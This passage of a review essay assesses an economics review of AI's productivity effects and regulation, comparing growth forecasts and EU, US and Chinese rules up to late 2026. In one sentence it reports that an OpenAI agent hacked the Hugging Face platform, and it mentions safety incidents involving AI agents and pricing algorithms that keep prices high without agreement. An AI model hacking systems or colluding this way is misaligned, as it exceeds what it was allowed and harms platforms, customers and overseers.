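| Baily and colleagues, as the review reports them | Productivity, US | 33% over 20 years | 1.4 (growth without AI) |
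| Baily and colleagues, efficiency only | Productivity, US | 18% over ten years | 1.7 |
| Baily and colleagues, with faster innovation | Productivity, US | 18% over ten years, plus 1 pp a year | 2.7, then 1.0 |
| July 2024 brief, upper figure | Described as GDP | 15% over ten years | 1.4 |
| Acemoglu | TFP, US | 0.7% over ten years | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel, task method | TFP | 0.68 pp a year | 0.68 |
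| Aghion and Bunel, past technologies | Productivity | 0.8 to 1.3 pp a year | 0.8–1.3 |
| OECD (2024) | TFP, US | 0.25 to 0.6 pp a year | 0.25–0.6 |
| OECD (2025) | Labour productivity, most exposed countries | 0.4 to 1.3 pp a year | 0.4–1.3 |
| Bergeaud | TFP, euro area | 2.9% over ten years | 0.3 |
| Misch and colleagues | TFP, Europe | 1.1% over five years | 0.2 |
| Arnon | Productivity and GDP, US | 1.5% by 2035 | 0.15 |
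| Georgieva | Growth | Half a point a year | 0.5 |

Several of these forecasts share sources, so they are not fully independent evidence. Acemoglu and Arnon both use the 23 percent from the computer vision study, and Misch and colleagues lower it to 18 percent to account for Europe's lower wages. Among the higher forecasts, the Bank for International Settlements modelled a boost of 1.5 percentage points a year, a figure it took from Goldman Sachs and from Baily and colleagues, who had judged a Goldman Sachs estimate reasonable.

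Models in which machines eventually do nearly everything produce much higher growth estimates. Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate full automation within 20 years and find growth of about 18 percent a year, with wages falling by about 85 percent. A model from the research group Epoch AI produces annual growth of 30 percent, although its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect such growth in the US within ten years. These results describe the effects of full automation but give little guidance on when it might happen.

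### Europe and the cost of regulation

Misch and colleagues estimate a 1.1 percent gain for Europe, which they describe as almost 60 percent above Acemoglu's estimate for the US. But they assume the gain takes five years, while Acemoglu assumes ten, so their annual rate is about three times as high. They chose the shorter period because AI's capabilities and adoption would probably change over a longer one.

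Results vary widely across the 44 scenarios, with Norway's gain ranging from almost nothing to 5.1 percent. Richer countries generally gain more, because high wages make saving labour more worthwhile and because they have more industries, such as finance, in which AI is useful. In the preferred scenario, Luxembourg gains 2 percent, more than four times as much as Romania, so AI could make poorer European countries catch up more slowly.

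Misch and colleagues also tested how much regulation might reduce the gain. Licensing and training rules for particular occupations cut it by about 15 percent, the EU's AI Act by a similar amount, and data privacy laws by 10 percent. Together they cut it by over 30 percent, or about a third of a percentage point over five years.

These results depend on the assumption that regulation halves what AI can do in every task, occupation or sector it affects. Misch and colleagues chose half as a compromise between no effect and a complete block. The exercise helps show how much of the economy the rules cover, but it does not measure how much they discourage firms from using AI, or count any benefits of the rules.

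### Productivity data from 2025 and 2026

There is still little evidence that AI has raised productivity across the economy. In Denmark, the gains workers reported had not shown up in their hours or earnings. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and a tool for making further inventions. They take this as a sign of faster labour productivity growth in the future.

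US labour productivity outside farming rose by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is 0.6 percentage points above the 1.5 percent that Goldman Sachs and the Congressional Budget Office used as a baseline in 2023. If AI had caused the whole difference, its effect would be well within the OECD's range and several times larger than Acemoglu's estimate.

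However, much of the improvement came in one quarter. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), which implies a rate of only about 1.6 percent over the previous three quarters. Quarterly figures are volatile, and the bureau gave no cause for the rise.

The data suggest that a boost of 1.5 pp a year had not yet begun, since growth would then be about 3 percent. This doesn't refute Hatzius and colleagues, whose ten-year period starts only after AI is widely adopted. An effect as small as Acemoglu estimates would be impossible to detect in a year of data. Official statistics may also miss some of the gain, because statisticians sometimes value cognitive work by the hours spent on it. If a team of analysts produces better reports in the same time, measured productivity may not change.

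## How the review described AI regulation, and what became of the rules

More than half of the review's main text concerns regulation. Comunale and Manera give six reasons why governments might regulate AI: competition, privacy, copyright, national security, ethics and bias, and financial stability. They chose reasons that were prominent in public debate or among regulators' stated aims, so the list shows what governments worried about in early 2024 and doesn't rank the risks by size.

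A company that already runs a search engine or an online shop collects data that a new rival cannot easily buy, which could limit competition in AI. Comunale and Manera considered this only a moderate risk, because each extra batch of data improves a model by less than the one before, and smaller open models can do as well as large ones on specialised work. They were more worried about chips and raw materials. Nvidia had an estimated 80 to 95 percent of its chip design market, and China produced 98 percent of the world's low-purity gallium, which some chips need.

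AI may also weaken competition between the firms that use it. Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high even if their owners never agree to. Companies can use AI to charge each customer the most they will pay, or to exploit psychological weaknesses that customers don't know they have. Personalised prices mainly move money from customers to firms, while manipulation makes society as a whole worse off.

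Comunale and Manera report Acemoglu's argument that people may receive almost nothing for their data even if they value privacy. Two neighbours of similar age and income probably have similar habits. If one sells her data cheaply, a company can guess much of what it wanted to know about the other and has little reason to pay him. Asking each person for consent doesn't solve this, because the neighbour who refuses still loses much of his privacy.

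The main risk to financial stability is that algorithms in different firms adopt similar strategies. If banks train trading models on the same small pool of market data, the models may all recommend selling at the same time. The sales push prices down, which may lead the models to recommend more sales. Each model could look sound on its own, so a supervisor who checked banks one at a time would miss the problem.

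Lambrecht and Tucker (2018) found that bias can have an economic cause. They placed a gender-neutral advertisement for science and technology careers on social media, and the platform showed it to more men than women. They traced the difference to other advertisers, who paid more to reach women and so outbid the careers advertisement. Economists had therefore produced evidence on at least one topic that regulators cared about, so the gap between policy and research is a little narrower than the review's abstract suggests.

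### What economic models recommend

There was still little theoretical work on regulating AI, but Comunale and Manera describe three models that weigh its benefits against its risks. In Acemoglu and Lensman's (2023) model, a new technology raises output but might cause a disaster that destroys part of what its users produce. As adoption proceeds, people learn how likely the disaster is, so the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up if the technology seems safe.

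Suppose a technology raises its users' output by 10 percent but has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case it destroys 60 percent of that increased output in the first year. If an economy with an output of 100 adopts it everywhere at once, the expected loss is 3.2 (a gain of 10, minus a 20 percent chance of losing 66). If a tenth of the economy tries it first, the expected loss is only 0.32. After a year everyone knows whether the technology is safe, and there is an 80 percent chance that the whole economy can adopt it and gain 10 a year.

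Firms will adopt the technology too fast if they pay for only part of the damage. In this example, firms that pay for half expect to gain 3.4 by adopting it everywhere at once. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxes that differ by sector or, as a second-best option, keeping the technology out of the sectors with the most to lose until people understand the risks better.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) study developers who choose how novel to make an algorithm and how many people to release it to. More novel algorithms are more useful, but the damage they might do is harder to predict, and developers bear only part of it. If nobody can test an algorithm on a small group first, a regulator can either ban anything above a certain level of novelty or make developers pay for all the damage. If testing is possible, the best policy is to require it for every algorithm and add limited liability for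 damage after full release. Approving only the algorithms that pass a test is not enough, because developers would then test algorithms that are too risky for the people in the trial.

Jones (2023) asks when society should stop using AI if it might cause human extinction. AI raises growth but adds a yearly chance that everyone dies. In a simple version with no other source of growth, society should stop when

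value of a year of life ÷ annual consumption = extra growth ÷ extra yearly risk of death

Suppose AI adds 10 percentage points to annual growth and 1 point to the annual risk of death, so the growth gain is 10 times the added risk. If people initially value a year of life at six times their annual consumption, they should use AI until they are rich enough to value it at 10 times. After they stop, the risk ends and living standards stay where they are. If every doubling of consumption is equally welcome, they should continue for 40 years and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the last, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a risk of about 4 percent. The numbers are illustrative, but the two answers differ only because of an assumption about preferences, which testing AI would not settle.

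Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) argue for making companies liable for the harm their AI causes, rather than checking AI before release. They think liability gives companies a reason to improve their data and safety while leaving them free to innovate. They would divide liability between developers and the firms that provide services with AI, depending on where the harm came from. Checks before release burden only developers, and large firms can afford them more easily than small ones.

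The case for liability is strongest where victims can identify the harm and companies can pay for it. A job applicant rejected by biased software may never learn of the bias, and it took an experiment to explain why women saw fewer careers advertisements. Liability also does little to deter developers from risking a disaster that would cost more than they own. The EU was considering separate liability rules for AI when the review came out, but the European Commission, its executive body, withdrew the proposal in 2025.

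### Three sets of rules

Comunale and Manera compare the EU's AI Act, the US executive order of October 2023 and China's interim measures of August 2023. The table shows how each dealt with the six concerns as of March 2024.

| Concern | EU AI Act | US executive order | China's interim measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Refers to existing competition law | Tells agencies to address concentration in key inputs | Ban using data, algorithms or platforms to monopolise |
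| Privacy | Builds on existing data protection law | Encourages techniques that protect privacy | Ban collecting unnecessary personal information |
| Copyright | General-purpose models need a copyright policy and a summary of training content | Asks the Copyright Office for recommendations | General duty to protect intellectual property |
| National security | Excludes purely military uses | Developers of the most powerful models must report to the government | Ban content that endangers national security |
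| Ethics and bias | Data and testing standards for high-risk uses | Calls for guidance and standards | Providers must take steps to prevent discrimination |
| Financial stability | Financial supervisors enforce the Act at the firms they oversee | Cybersecurity advice for financial institutions | Nothing specific |

The UK preferred principles that depended on how people used AI, Brazil was drafting a law similar to the EU's, Japan leaned towards voluntary guidelines, and India had no AI legislation under way.

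The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by risk before companies sell or use them, an approach called ex-ante risk assessment. It bans some uses, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, need testing, documentation, human oversight and a formal assessment before release. Companies must tell users when they are talking to a chatbot, and the Act adds no duties for low-risk systems such as spam filters. General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have separate rules that are stricter for the most advanced ones.

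The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, and the bans on eight of them took effect in February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The Commission can now also demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order companies to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

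The Commission began using these powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could recall AI models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to Stan (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

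EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. Companies can therefore adopt AI widely in hiring and lending before the Act's safeguards for those uses apply, which is almost the reverse of what Acemoglu and Lensman recommend.

**The United States.** President Biden's executive order set out eight principles and gave federal agencies deadlines to write guidelines for their own areas. Most of it could not bind companies without further legislation. The main exception required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. The order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

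President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The US is roughly back where it was in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary promises to the Biden administration about testing their systems.

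China's interim measures apply only to generative AI services for the public. An earlier draft also covered research and development, but the government narrowed its scope and added encouragement for the industry. Providers are responsible for what their systems produce, which must respect "Core Socialist Values". They must correct unlawful content, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. The authorities can issue warnings, suspend a service or prosecute.

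Comunale and Manera classify this as ex-post liability, meaning companies are held responsible for harm after it happens. The classification is only partly right, because a security assessment is closer to the EU's method.

China has since added to these rules. It has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and an amended cybersecurity law with provisions on AI took effect in January 2026. In November 2026 the Chinese news site ifeng reported that the country's economic planning agency would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

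### Were the warnings right?

Comunale and Manera warned that rules might be obsolete by the time they applied, unless their definitions were flexible. The best test of this warning is the EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021. Its rules for high-risk systems will apply more than six years after that proposal. Lawmakers also had to amend the Act within two years of its taking force, through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). One change was a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and the amending law justifies it by citing developments in technology and society since 2024.

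Technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready, which made compliance harder than lawmakers had expected. The rules were postponed for this reason, not because they were out of date.

The rules for general-purpose models have held up better because lawmakers described the risks broadly. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) applies these rules to AI agents and to the risk of AI acting outside human control, neither of which was a major public concern in 2021.

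The Act's general exemption for models that companies have not yet put on the market may cause more trouble. It makes sense if an unreleased model can do little harm. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. If something similar happens while a company is still testing a model, the exemption could limit what the Commission can do.

In the US, politics made the rules obsolete before technology could. The executive order lasted less than 15 months.

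The other warning was that countries might loosen their rules to attract AI companies, which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call a "race to the bottom". The EU has loosened its rules by postponing the high-risk duties, narrowing its definition of a safety component and weakening a requirement for companies to ensure that their staff understand AI. The US has gone further, and it also opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation, as Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

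For this to be a race, countries would have to be loosening their rules in response to each other or to keep companies from leaving. The EU mostly cited the burden of compliance as the reason for its changes, and it made them while adding a ban and starting to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Companies also can't escape the Act by moving abroad, because it applies to anyone who sells AI in the EU. They could keep their products out of Europe, but evidence is lacking on how often they do so because of the Act. Misch and colleagues' estimate of how much the Act reduces productivity depends on an assumption about how much it restricts AI.

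Comunale and Manera hoped that closer international cooperation would prevent such a race. Finland and Norway now lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries have signed the initiative, and the EU supports it. Without the US, it will probably have little influence over most of the leading developers.

### Errors in the legal account

Comunale and Manera contradict themselves on copyright. They write that among the new regulations "only the US AI Executive Order mentions copyright explicitly", but ten pages later they report that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission now enforces both duties. Comunale and Manera are similarly inconsistent on China, listing a duty to protect intellectual property in the main text but reporting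 no direct provisions on copyright in the appendix.

Comunale and Manera's discussion of who owns what AI produces is better supported. None of the three texts settled the question, and courts disagreed. A US judge ruled that copyright requires a human author, while a Beijing court protected AI-generated images because they reflected a person's intellectual effort.

Two of the three penalties Comunale and Manera give for breaking the AI Act are also wrong or misleading. They correctly give the maximum for banned practices as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For incorrect information, they give €7.5 million or 1.5 percent, but the published text, the European Union's *Article 99* (2024), has 1 percent. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is therefore €100 million, not €150 million. The 1.5 percent probably comes from the political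 agreement of December 2023, which lawmakers later revised.

The middle penalty, €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, covers breaches of a long list of duties on providers, importers, distributors and users of AI, including the transparency rules. Comunale and Manera describe it as applying only to "a failure to notify unacceptable applications". They also leave out the separate fines for developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, these developers can be fined up to 3 percent of turnover for giving the Commission incorrect information, twice the figure in the review. Comunale and Manera's July 2024 brief gives no penalty figures.

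According to footnotes in the appendix, the authors structured the accounts of EU, US and UK rules "with the help of gen-AI tools". It is unclear from the footnotes whether the tools also drafted text. Some of the wording is oddly tentative. For example, the appendix says the AI Act "will likely require" transparent handling of personal data, although the European Parliament had already approved the text. But there is no good reason to blame AI for the errors above, because the penalties and the claim about copyright are in the main text, and the Chinese part of the appendix has no disclosure of AI use.

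### Financial stability

Comunale and Manera found that none of the countries they considered had focused directly on the risks of AI to financial stability. They reasonably suggest that this is because independent bodies such as central banks usually handle these risks. Any rules on them may therefore appear outside AI laws.

The concern has since grown and changed. In October 2026, Georgieva worried less about trading algorithms than about how companies pay for AI. The largest cloud companies' share of bonds issued by financially sound borrowers had risen from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. These companies also invest in AI developers, which then buy computing capacity from them. If the developers' revenue disappoints, losses could spread through their lenders, investors and suppliers. She also warned that AI speeds up cyberattacks on banks and payment systems.

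Her main remedies are existing tools, such as requiring banks to hold enough capital and limiting how much they can lend to connected borrowers. She also recommends testing whether banks could withstand a cyberattack, and reports that regulators have increased international coordination. These measures would help if a large AI company defaulted or a payment system failed, but much less if banks' models all recommended selling at once.
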